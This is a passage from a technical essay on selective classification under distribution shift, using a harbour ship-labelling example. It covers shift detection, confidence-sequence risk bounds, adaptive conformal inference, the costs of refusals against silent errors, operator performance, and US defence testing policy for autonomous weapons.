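Some shifts barely affect confidence but change how often the classifier predicts each class. *SHIFT-JEV* tested several detectors on streams of 400 decisions in which conditions changed halfway. One detector used a chi-square test to compare the labels predicted in the latest 50 decisions with their usual frequencies. When every decision after the change came from news stories with a new mix of topics, this test raised an alarm in 95 percent of streams with the smaller model and 99 percent with the larger, after about 36 decisions. Detectors based on confidence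 or on distance from familiar text caught the change in at most 1 percent of these streams.

Those detectors failed because a class-mix shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged. A story about sport is as familiar as before, and the model is as confident about it. Only the number of sports stories changes, and the predicted labels reflect that directly. If the harbour station normally labels 40 of every 50 vessels large and 10 small, and in July it labels 15 large and 35 small, the chi-square statistic is

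$$\frac{(15-40)^2}{40} + \frac{(35-10)^2}{10} \approx 78,$$

whereas a single test at the 5 percent level needs only 3.84. The count should include the labels that the system withholds. Otherwise a change in which images pass the threshold could look like a change in traffic.

Confidence would be more informative if some classes were harder than others. In the earlier harbour example, where the classifier refuses small craft more often than large vessels, the summer traffic lowers coverage from 84 to 69 percent. An operator could detect that shift from the refusal rate alone.

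The label test raised false alarms in 6 and 10 percent of streams without a shift, against a target of 5 percent. The researchers conclude that their simulated alarm levels were somewhat optimistic. But 10 percent is only five streams out of 50, and a test with a true false alarm rate of 5 percent would raise false alarms in five or more of 50 streams about one time in ten.

A more important limitation is that the class-mix shifts in this experiment did not lower accuracy, so the test was detecting changes that needed no response. Such changes can cause many alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor to the scores of classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. When the harmless prompts for one classifier came from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the monitor's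 false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent.

### Checking a sample of the answers

A small audit of accepted answers measures the error rate directly. In Case B, the chance that 20 randomly chosen answers are all correct is

$$(1-0.308)^{20} \approx 0.0006.$$

One error isn't enough to justify an alarm, because even at the old risk of 2.4 percent, an audit of 20 answers contains at least one error 38 percent of the time. If the station waits for three errors, it raises a false alarm in about 1 percent of audits under the old conditions and misses Case B in about 3 percent. Twenty labels are therefore far more informative here than the refusal rate over 1,000 images.

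Detecting a smaller rise in risk takes a larger audit. If selective risk went from 2.4 to 5 percent, the same rule would raise an alarm only about 8 percent of the time. Reliably distinguishing the two rates would take roughly 300 checked answers. Checked answers also take time to accumulate. A station that checks one answer in 20 releases 400 answers before it has checked 20, and in Case B about 123 of those 400 are wrong.

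The operator already labels every refused image, but comparing those labels with the ones the classifier withheld gives only the error rate among refusals. The table shows this comparison for 10,000 images in an earlier example, where the ranking gets worse while accuracy stays at 90 percent.

| | Before | After the ranking gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Refused images | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Withheld labels that were wrong | 800 (47%) | 350 (21%) |
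| Silent errors | 200 | 650 |
| Selective risk | 2.4% | 7.8% |

Of the mistakes that used to reach the operator, 450 now pass the threshold. The operator would see a queue of the same length with fewer wrong labels, and might conclude that the classifier had improved. Labeling more refused images would not correct this impression, because the system released no answers for them.

The remedy is to also send the operator a random sample of accepted images, preferably without the classifier's label. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) makes random sampling an explicit condition of its risk bound. The station may use earlier results to decide how many labels to request, but it has to draw the images uniformly from the recent window. The bound would not hold if the station checked only the answers that looked doubtful.

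### Risk bounds that stay valid as labels arrive

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a station runs an independent test each day with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is 64 percent even if nothing changes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning system should ignore harmless shifts and allow continuous monitoring without raising the false-alarm rate. They use confidence sequences, which give a new bound on the error rate after each label. All these bounds hold at once with a stated probability, so an engineer can check them after every label and stop at any time. The system raises an alarm when the lower bound on the new error rate exceeds the old error rate by more than an agreed tolerance.

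*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the running test risk, which is the average risk over all time steps so far. This average responds slowly after a long period of low risk. If the station has checked 900 answers at a risk of 2.4 percent and then 100 at Case B's 30.8 percent, the running average is only 5.2 percent.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also monitors a model's observed losses, and the expected delay in detecting a rise in risk is shorter when the rise is larger.

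Lamaakal and colleagues avoid the dilution by bounding the error rate in a recent window. If $\hat R$ is the error rate among $n$ randomly chosen images from the window, the basic form of their upper bound is

$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\delta}},$$

which holds for every $n$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. To cover many windows, they also divide $\delta$ among the time steps, which widens the margin as time passes. The bound applies to all images in the window, but a station could sample only from the accepted ones and bound selective risk instead.

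This convenience requires many more labels. At 95 percent confidence, the margin is 25 percentage points with 100 labels and about 9 points with 1,000. Certifying a 5 percent error rate would take about 4,000 labels with no classifier errors, compared with 59 for a binomial bound that the station checks once. Much of the difference arises because the formula does not account for low error rates varying less from sample to sample, and tighter confidence sequences exist.

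Label delay is another limitation. If labels arrive 50 steps late, as in the paper's experiments, the window has to end 50 steps before the present, so the bound doesn't account for more recent changes, such as newly arrived fog.

When the bound exceeds the target error rate, the controller hands inputs to a person and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. The paper's test used tissue slides from several hospitals and a target of 20 percent.

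| Method | Steps above the target | Steps to detect the shift | Steps to recover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 22 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Abstention by confidence only | 14 | 24 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Controller without the risk bound | 7 | 19 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Controller with the risk bound | 0 | 20 | 62 | 24.6 |

All four methods detected the shift at about the same time, so the improvement came from what the system did afterwards. The costs raise a doubt about the bound, though. Each label costs 0.05 units, so a total cost of 24.6 allows at most 492 labels over the whole stream. Even if one window used all of them, the margin would be about 13 points, and the system would keep answering only if the audited error rate were below about 7 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence for handing off inputs when a check fails than for this formula.

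### Adaptive conformal inference

A station could also adjust its system after every label instead of waiting for an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for the label sets of conformal prediction. Let $\alpha$ be the intended failure rate, such as 10 percent, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set for input $t$ missed the true label and 0 otherwise. The method updates its working failure rate by

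$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. With a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.1 points, which makes them smaller.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. When the working rate reaches zero or less, the set contains every label and can't miss. When it reaches one or more, the set is empty and always misses. The working rate therefore can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, and over $T$ inputs

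$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With a starting value of 10 percent and a step size of 0.01, the average failure rate is within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 inputs and within 1 point after 10,000. This holds for any shift, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream, so a month with very few misses can offset a night with many. The guarantee also applies to set coverage, not selective risk.

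The method needs feedback that is hard to provide. Each update uses the true label of the latest input, whether or not the system answered, but at the harbour the operator labels only the refused images. If the system treated every uncorrected answer as right, silent errors, which are its most dangerous mistakes, would count as successes. Each one would make the next set smaller and the method less cautious.

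### Keeping the old refusal rate or the old error rate

After an alarm, the station can set a new threshold to restore either the old coverage or the old selective risk. Restoring coverage is easy because the station only has to sort recent scores and set the threshold just above the lowest 17 percent to keep answering 83 percent of images.

This works well after a change like the firmware update in the earlier example, which lowered every score equally. In Case B, it makes matters worse. Raising coverage from 78 back to 83 percent means accepting 500 more images out of 10,000, and 73 percent of the refused images have wrong labels. If the extra images are typical of the refused ones, selective risk rises from 30.8 to 33.3 percent. The operator's queue also returns to its normal length, which removes the only visible sign of the problem.

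To restore the old risk, the station needs new labels or an assumption about what changed. With new labels, it can certify a threshold again using the methods for unchanged conditions, provided conditions stay as they are now. To certify a stricter threshold, it needs only the audited answers that would still pass. To certify a looser one, it also needs labels for images it currently refuses, which the operator's ordinary work can supply. The station must then weight the two kinds of label to correct for how often it sampled each. If it audits one answer in 20 and labels every refusal, each audited answer must count 20 times.

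Under class-mix shift, the station can estimate its new risk without new labels. The label test in *SHIFT-JEV* derives from a method that also corrects for such shifts, using the classifier's known pattern of mistakes. Suppose the classifier calls 95 percent of large vessels large and mistakes 10 percent of small craft for large vessels. If $\pi$ is the true share of large vessels, the share it calls large is

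$$0.95\pi + 0.10(1-\pi).$$

If the classifier calls 35.5 percent of July's vessels large, the true share is 30 percent. Using each group's error and refusal rates from the earlier harbour example, that share gives a selective risk of 6.5 percent and coverage of 69 percent. The station can compare this predicted coverage with its actual coverage. If actual coverage is 60 percent, something besides the class mix has changed and the risk estimate is unreliable. A match supports the assumption that only the class mix has changed but doesn't prove it, because the classifier can make more confident mistakes without any change in coverage.

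The simplest response is to switch to a stricter threshold prepared in advance. *SHIFT-JEV* did this after an alarm from either its distance detector or its label test. With the smaller model on exam questions, the share of streams whose selective risk exceeded 10 percent fell from 98 to 44 percent, while coverage fell from 18 to 9 percent. With the larger model, the share of such streams fell only from 100 to 84 percent.

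In one environment, where half the requests were outside the listed intents, the switch made the smaller model's results worse. Coverage fell from 14 to 5 percent, and the share of streams over the target rose from 20 to 38 percent. Part of that rise may be due to small samples, because only about nine answers remained in each stream and a single mistake could put the error rate above 10 percent. But average selective risk also rose, from 7.2 to 8.6 percent, so the stricter threshold did not appear to remove the riskier answers.

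Leong studied a more ambitious response that uses density-ratio weights. After an alarm, the system estimates the weights with a model that distinguishes calibration prompts from new ones, then recomputes its conformal sets. It answers only if the set contains exactly one of the two labels, "harmful" and "harmless". The target set coverage was 90 percent. The table shows the results on reworded harmful prompts.

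| Classifier | Set coverage before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The weights had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers. Their internal features have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with only 300 calibration prompts the model separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration prompt the lowest permitted weight, and equal weights barely change the sets. The effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, which is normally a good sign but here meant the reweighting had failed.

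Reducing the features to 32 dimensions helped on another shift, a collection of real prompts written to get around safety rules. This raised set coverage by 33 points to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and by 20.5 points to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this on the other shifts.

The calibration set is a more basic problem because it contained only harmless prompts, while Leong labelled every prompt after the shift harmful. At the harbour, this would be like calibrating on ferries alone and then testing on fishing boats alone. Harmless prompts provide no direct evidence of how often a classifier misses harmful ones, however the system weights them. The experiment also combines a change in wording with a complete change in labels, so it can't show how well the method would handle either one separately.

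Leong also did not measure how often the system would abstain. A set that contains both labels always includes the true one, but the system would abstain on that prompt, so some of the improvement in coverage may have come from more abstentions. The weighting differs from Tibshirani and colleagues' method in several ways, and Leong claims no guarantee for it. He tested the alarm and the conformal sets separately, so the results don't show how the two would perform together in deployment.

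## Weighing silent errors against refusals

When a change in conditions leaves a station with fewer silent errors but more refusals, the station can decide whether it is better off by putting a price on each. Suppose a silent error costs 20 units and a refusal costs 1, the price of a review by an operator who always finds the right label. The total cost is then

$$20 \times \text{silent errors} + 1 \times \text{refusals}.$$

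The table applies this to the four invented cases of 10,000 images, with three other prices for comparison.

| Case | Silent errors | Refusals | Price 1 | Price 5 | Price 20 | Price 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 1,700 | 1,900 | 2,700 | 5,700 | 11,700 |
| A: confidence falls everywhere | 100 | 6,300 | 6,400 | 6,800 | 8,300 | 11,300 |
| B: confident mistakes | 2,400 | 2,200 | 4,600 | 14,200 | 50,200 | 122,200 |
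| C: only accuracy changes | 800 | 3,800 | 4,600 | 7,800 | 19,800 | 43,800 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At a price of 20, Case B costs six times as much as Case A. The order reverses if silent errors are cheap enough. If $r$ is the price of a silent error, the two cases cost the same when

$$100r + 6{,}300 = 2{,}400r + 2{,}200,$$

which gives $r \approx 1.8$. Below that price, the long queue in Case A is worse than the 2,300 extra mistakes in Case B. That might be reasonable for sorting holiday photographs, but hardly for identifying ships.

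When a silent error is given more than 46 times the weight of a refusal, Case A has a lower weighted total of errors and refusals than the baseline. Haze doesn't make the classifier better, so this suggests the threshold was already too lenient in clear weather for such a high weight.

Because an error counts 20 times as much as a refusal, the classifier is worth using only if its selective risk is below 1 in 20, or 5 percent. Selective risk is well above that in cases B and C, so the station would do better to switch the classifier off and send everything to the operators, if it had enough of them.

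### When operators can't review every refusal

Suppose the operators can review only 2,000 of every 10,000 images. The baseline's 1,700 refusals are within that limit, but Case A's 6,300 exceed it, so 4,300 vessels go unlabeled. If each unlabeled vessel counts as 10 units of loss, half as much as a silent error, the totals change considerably.

| Case | Reviewed | Never reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
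| Baseline | 1,700 | 0 | 5,700 |
| A: confidence falls everywhere | 2,000 | 4,300 | 47,000 |
| B: confident mistakes | 2,000 | 200 | 52,000 |
| C: only accuracy changes | 2,000 | 1,800 | 36,000 |
| Refuse everything | 2,000 | 8,000 | 82,000 |

The total penalty in Case A is now almost as high as in Case B, and it becomes higher if the penalty for an unlabelled vessel is more than about 11 units. Switching the classifier off is now the worst option.

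Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty, but in a shared queue, refusing one image can make it worse to refuse another. While the operators have time, the station should answer when the label has at least a 95 percent chance of being right, as before. Once the queue is full, each further refusal leaves a vessel unlabelled, which is half as bad as an error, so the station should answer when the chance is at least 50 percent.

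The price starts to rise before the queue is full, because each extra image delays the ones behind it. In the simplest queueing model, with one operator, random arrivals and random review times, one more refusal adds

$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho)^2}$$

review times to the total time that images spend waiting and under review. Here $\rho$ is the share of the operator's time already in use. An extra refusal adds 4 review times at half capacity, 44 at the baseline's 85 percent and 400 at 95 percent.

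In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of sending a case to an expert depends on the current queue and includes both waiting and review. The system receives the true label only for cases it defers, and only after an expert has dealt with them, so a long queue also delays the labels the system needs to improve.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) sets a separate long-run limit for each agent, meaning each person or model that handles cases. A single overall budget would instead allow every task to go to the same agent as long as the total stayed within budget. But a long-run limit may not prevent a surge in refusals in a single week. A station that averages 1,700 refusals per 10,000 images over a year could still have 6,300 per 10,000 in a week of fog.

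To lower the threshold as the queue grows, the station would need a certificate for every threshold it might use. Fog may also fill the queue when the confidence scores are least reliable, and a label with a score of 0.5 might then have much less than an even chance of being right.

### How people perform on refused images

The calculations so far assume that operators label every refused image correctly. If they mislabel a share $h$ of these images, the expected loss from a refusal rises from 1 to $1 + 20h$. Answering then has a lower expected loss than refusing whenever the classifier's chance of error is below $h + 0.05$.

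Operator errors can also make a system much less accurate than its selective risk suggests, for example when operators have time to label every refused image but mislabel 20 percent of them.

| Case | Classifier's silent errors | Operators' errors | Wrong labels overall | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 340 | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| A: confidence falls everywhere | 100 | 1,260 | 13.6% | 2.7% |
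| B: confident mistakes | 2,400 | 440 | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| C: only accuracy changes | 800 | 760 | 15.6% | 12.9% |

Case A's selective risk is almost as low as the baseline's, but it produces two and a half times as many wrong labels and is nearly as bad as Case C. The classifier would have mislabelled 30 percent of the images it refuses in Case A, and the operators improve on that only slightly. If the operators mislabelled more than about 25 percent, their reviews would not be worthwhile.

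People may well do worse on refused images than on ordinary ones, because poor evidence affects them too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) asked people recruited online to judge images without seeing the model's prediction. They were right on 66.3 percent of the images that the model got right. On the images it got wrong, where human help would matter most, they were right on 50.5 percent, no better than the half expected from guessing.

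People were also more accurate when they could see whether the model had deferred, averaging 60.4 percent compared with 57.4 percent when they couldn't. They were less accurate when they could see the model's prediction, averaging 57.8 percent compared with 60.2 percent without it. The harbour station might therefore tell its operators that the classifier refused an image but hide the label it would have given. The differences are only two or three percentage points, though, and trained operators might respond differently.

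Abstention can also change the kind of mistake people make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who used a model's predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The researchers selected 28 of 135 predictions, and for some participants the system abstained on these. The model's average accuracy was 10 percent on the 28 and 91 percent on the other 107. Abstention reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition the patient has.

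The researchers used the correct answers to choose the 28 predictions, so that flaws in an abstention rule wouldn't affect the result. A real threshold would refuse some correct predictions and show some wrong ones. The increase in false negatives is especially worrying for a station that looks for threats. If operators take "the system is unsure" to mean "there is probably nothing there", a refusal could make them less likely to notice a hostile vessel.

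Operators also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as a function of how much work a person has already done. Its system uses both the current input and this workload to decide whether to defer, and it keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose an operator at the harbour mislabels 5 percent of refused images at the start of a shift and 15 percent at the end. The loss from a refusal doubles from 2 units to 4, so the minimum confidence at which the classifier should answer falls from 90 to 80 percent.

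### The argument for refusing when in doubt

Engineers often treat refusal as the cautious choice. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A refusal does no harm beyond the cost of a review.
2. A person will judge the refused input better than the classifier would.
3. The person will do so in time.
4. The system should therefore refuse whenever it is in doubt.

This argument works well for reading medical slides when another specialist is available and the result can wait a day. It is weaker for target recognition, where a system may have only seconds to tell a threat from a civilian object and both mistakes are grave.

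Whether a refusal is safe depends on what happens if nobody acts on it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapon systems to complete engagements within a time frame, area and other constraints consistent with the commander's intentions. A system that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This protects people the weapon might hit by mistake, but not the crew of a ship under attack, for whom an unanswered refusal has the same result as wrongly labeling the attacker "civilian".

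Let $q$ be the probability that an object is a threat, $M$ the cost of missing a threat and $W$ the cost of treating a civilian object as one. Let $t$ be the share of refused threats on which nobody acts in time, and $f$ the share of refused civilian objects that operators call threats. If a review costs 1 unit, the expected cost of a refusal is

$$1 + q\,t\,M + (1-q)\,f\,W.$$

Suppose $q$ is 10 percent and each mistake carries a loss of 100 units. The average loss is then 90 units for the label "threat" and 10 for the label "civilian". The average loss for a refusal includes 1 unit for the operator's attention. It totals 2 units if operators miss a tenth of the refused threats and never mistake a civilian object for a threat, and 6.5 if they also call 5 percent of civilian objects threats. If they never mistake a civilian object for a threat but nobody responds in time, the total is 11.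 Refusing is then slightly worse than answering "civilian", because it has the same result and also takes up an operator's attention.

Refusal is therefore the better choice over much of this range, but its advantage depends on the operators' accuracy and speed. Both can get worse in the same fog that lowers the classifier's confidence. If the radar delivers four sweeps instead of sixteen, the operator also has only four. Operators can do better than the classifier if they have other information, such as a radio call or a second sensor, or time to wait for a clearer view. The calculation is also not an authorisation to use force; the directive separately requires people who use these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

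*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for faster adoption of autonomous systems. Its main concern is lack of time. It describes strike missions in Ukraine that need three to six people for each small drone, and it predicts that operators will have more data than they can process. It also notes that jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link between a drone and its operator. A refusal would then reach nobody. The paper concludes that indefinite caution "is not a neutral posture."

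These are good reasons to doubt that a person will always answer in time, but they don't show that the classifier's answer would be right. In Case B, the queue is full and 31 percent of the classifier's answers are wrong. In such cases, changing the threshold may not solve the problem, and the station may need better sensors, more staff, or limits on where it uses the system.

An opponent makes the choice harder because it can change the system's inputs. It may gain from a missed threat or from the consequences of a strike on civilians. An opponent that can make many objects look doubtful can fill the queue so that a real threat has to wait, and if it can disguise a threat as something familiar and harmless, the wrong label may pass the threshold. A stricter threshold stops confident mistakes only if they score below it, and it makes the queue easier to fill. Error and refusal rates measured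 in ordinary bad weather may therefore be far lower than the rates in a conflict.

### Unequal effects across groups and object types

Giving all errors one weight and all refusals another can hide whom they harm, as with the large vessels and small craft in the earlier harbour example.

| | Large vessels | Small craft |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 10% | 40% |
| Selective risk | 1.1% | 10% |
| Cost per vessel at a price of 20 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

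In January, when four in five vessels are large, overall selective risk is 2.4 percent and the system seems to work well. But when it gives an answer, it is nine times as likely to be wrong about a small craft as about a large vessel. Small craft also account for half of all refusals but only a fifth of the traffic, so they bear much of the delay when the queue is long.

The blond men in the earlier celebrity photographs fared badly in the same way. Jones and colleagues found that selective classification can work well when the classifier is equally accurate on every group before it refuses anything. This suggests improving the classifier on small craft before adjusting its threshold. Jones and colleagues focused on accuracy and left the drawbacks of abstention, and whether unequal coverage is fair, to later work.

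*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) addresses part of that problem with a method that adjusts an existing classifier to meet limits on both disparities and abstention. The method needs only unlabelled data, and with enough of it can meet both limits however good or bad the original classifier is. In their experiments, a moderate abstention rate avoided the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

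A station could repeat such an adjustment after conditions change, since unlabelled images are easy to collect. But these images can only show how often each group gets each answer or a refusal, not whether small craft get wrong answers more often than large vessels. Under the method's guarantees, the error rate still depends on the quality of the original classifier.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is hard at the harbour because the group is part of what the classifier has to work out. If it mistook a fishing boat for a cargo ship, it would apply the cargo-ship threshold. The station could instead group vessels by an independent measurement, such as length on radar, but this fails for fishing boats with radar reflectors. Even if every vessel were grouped correctly, a stricter threshold for small craft would send even more of them to the operators.

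### What defence policy asks for

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapons, so a harbour station that only labels ships would fall outside it. Its policy section calls for realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and for systems robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. That section sets no maximum error or refusal rate, but the directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

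The directive mainly aims to prevent "unintended engagements". The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, defines these as uses of force that damage people or objects the operators didn't intend to target. It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Missed threats and needless refusals don't count as unintended engagements, so a system that refused everything would have none, although it would fail the directive's separate requirement to function as anticipated.

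The directive also requires monitoring to detect when a change in the system or its surroundings calls for new tests. That requirement suits the problem of a fixed threshold well, but the policy section doesn't specify which quantities to monitor. According to NOTUS's 2026 news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive mentions AI but leaves guidance on AI testing practices to the department's chief digital and AI officer.

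The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions, excluding generative AI and reinforcement learning. Test plans must include a plan for monitoring the system in service and measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Testers must also evaluate response time, workload and how well people and machines work together. Their independent test data should include examples unlike the training data, and testers must support the timely detection of drift.

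The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions a model makes over a dataset, and it doesn't require a refusal rate. The definition doesn't specify how to count a refusal, and the results for the four cases depend heavily on that choice.

| Case | Accuracy among answers | Correct answers as a share of all images | Accuracy if the classifier answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|
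| Baseline | 97.6% | 81% | 90% |
| A: confidence falls everywhere | 97.3% | 36% | 80% |
| B: confident mistakes | 69.2% | 54% | 60% |
| C: only accuracy changes | 87.1% | 54% | 60% |

Case A would look the same as the baseline in a test report that gave only accuracy among answers. Cases B and C would look the same under either of the other measures, although Case B has three times as many silent errors as Case C.

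Recall, the share of actual threats that the system correctly identifies, has a similar problem. Suppose a test contains 100 threats, and the system identifies 57, refuses 40 and labels 3 as harmless. The manual's definition divides by all actual threats, so recall is 57 percent. A system that refused none and labelled 43 as harmless would have the same recall, but its operators would have no warning about any of the 43. The manual allows programmes to add measures that suit their mission, so a programme could report refusals separately without changing the rules.

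The rules are under revision. The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, 2026, the White House ordered an update by September 3 and yearly reviews after that in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new version appears to have been published by early October. The White House also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, though some of these may be classified.

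The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Neither definition settles whether a refusal is a failure. In Case A, the error rate among answers is almost as low as in the baseline, so the system might count as robust by that measure even though it refuses 63 percent of its inputs. The updated directive could remove this ambiguity by requiring programmes to set limits for both the error rate and the refusal rate.

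### What a test report would need to state

A useful report would give coverage and selective risk for each condition at the threshold the system will use. The table shows how this might look, with 95 percent confidence intervals, if the station tested 1,000 images under each of the four invented sets of conditions.

| Condition | Coverage | Silent errors | Selective risk | Interval for selective risk | Needless refusals |
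|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83% | 20 | 2.4% | 1.5–3.7% | 90 |
| A: confidence falls everywhere | 37% | 10 | 2.7% | 1.3–4.9% | 440 |
| B: confident mistakes | 78% | 240 | 31% | 28–34% | 60 |
| C: only accuracy changes | 62% | 80 | 13% | 10–16% | 60 |

Each coverage figure would also need an interval of about three percentage points either way. The interval for selective risk is wider in Case A than in the baseline because it is based on 370 answers instead of 830. The testers would need about 2,240 images in haze to get 830 answers. These intervals assume independent images, so 30 frames of the same ferry shouldn't count as 30 independent images.

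Combining the four conditions would give 65 percent coverage and a selective risk of 13.5 percent. Those figures depend on how many images the testers happened to collect in each condition, and they would hide both the long queue in Case A and the confident mistakes in Case B.

The report should also break the results down by object type and by direction of error, since calling a threat harmless and calling a ferry a threat have different consequences. For refused images, it should give the operators' error rate, the time they took and the number of images they never reached. CNAS (2025), a security research institute, warns that a system's technical measures may not correspond directly to its performance in operation. The operators' results would help show how large that gap is.

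Under some conditions, the system will answer few images or none. If it answers 20 images without an error, the true selective risk could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. If it answers none, selective risk is undefined, and evaluators should report it that way rather than as zero.
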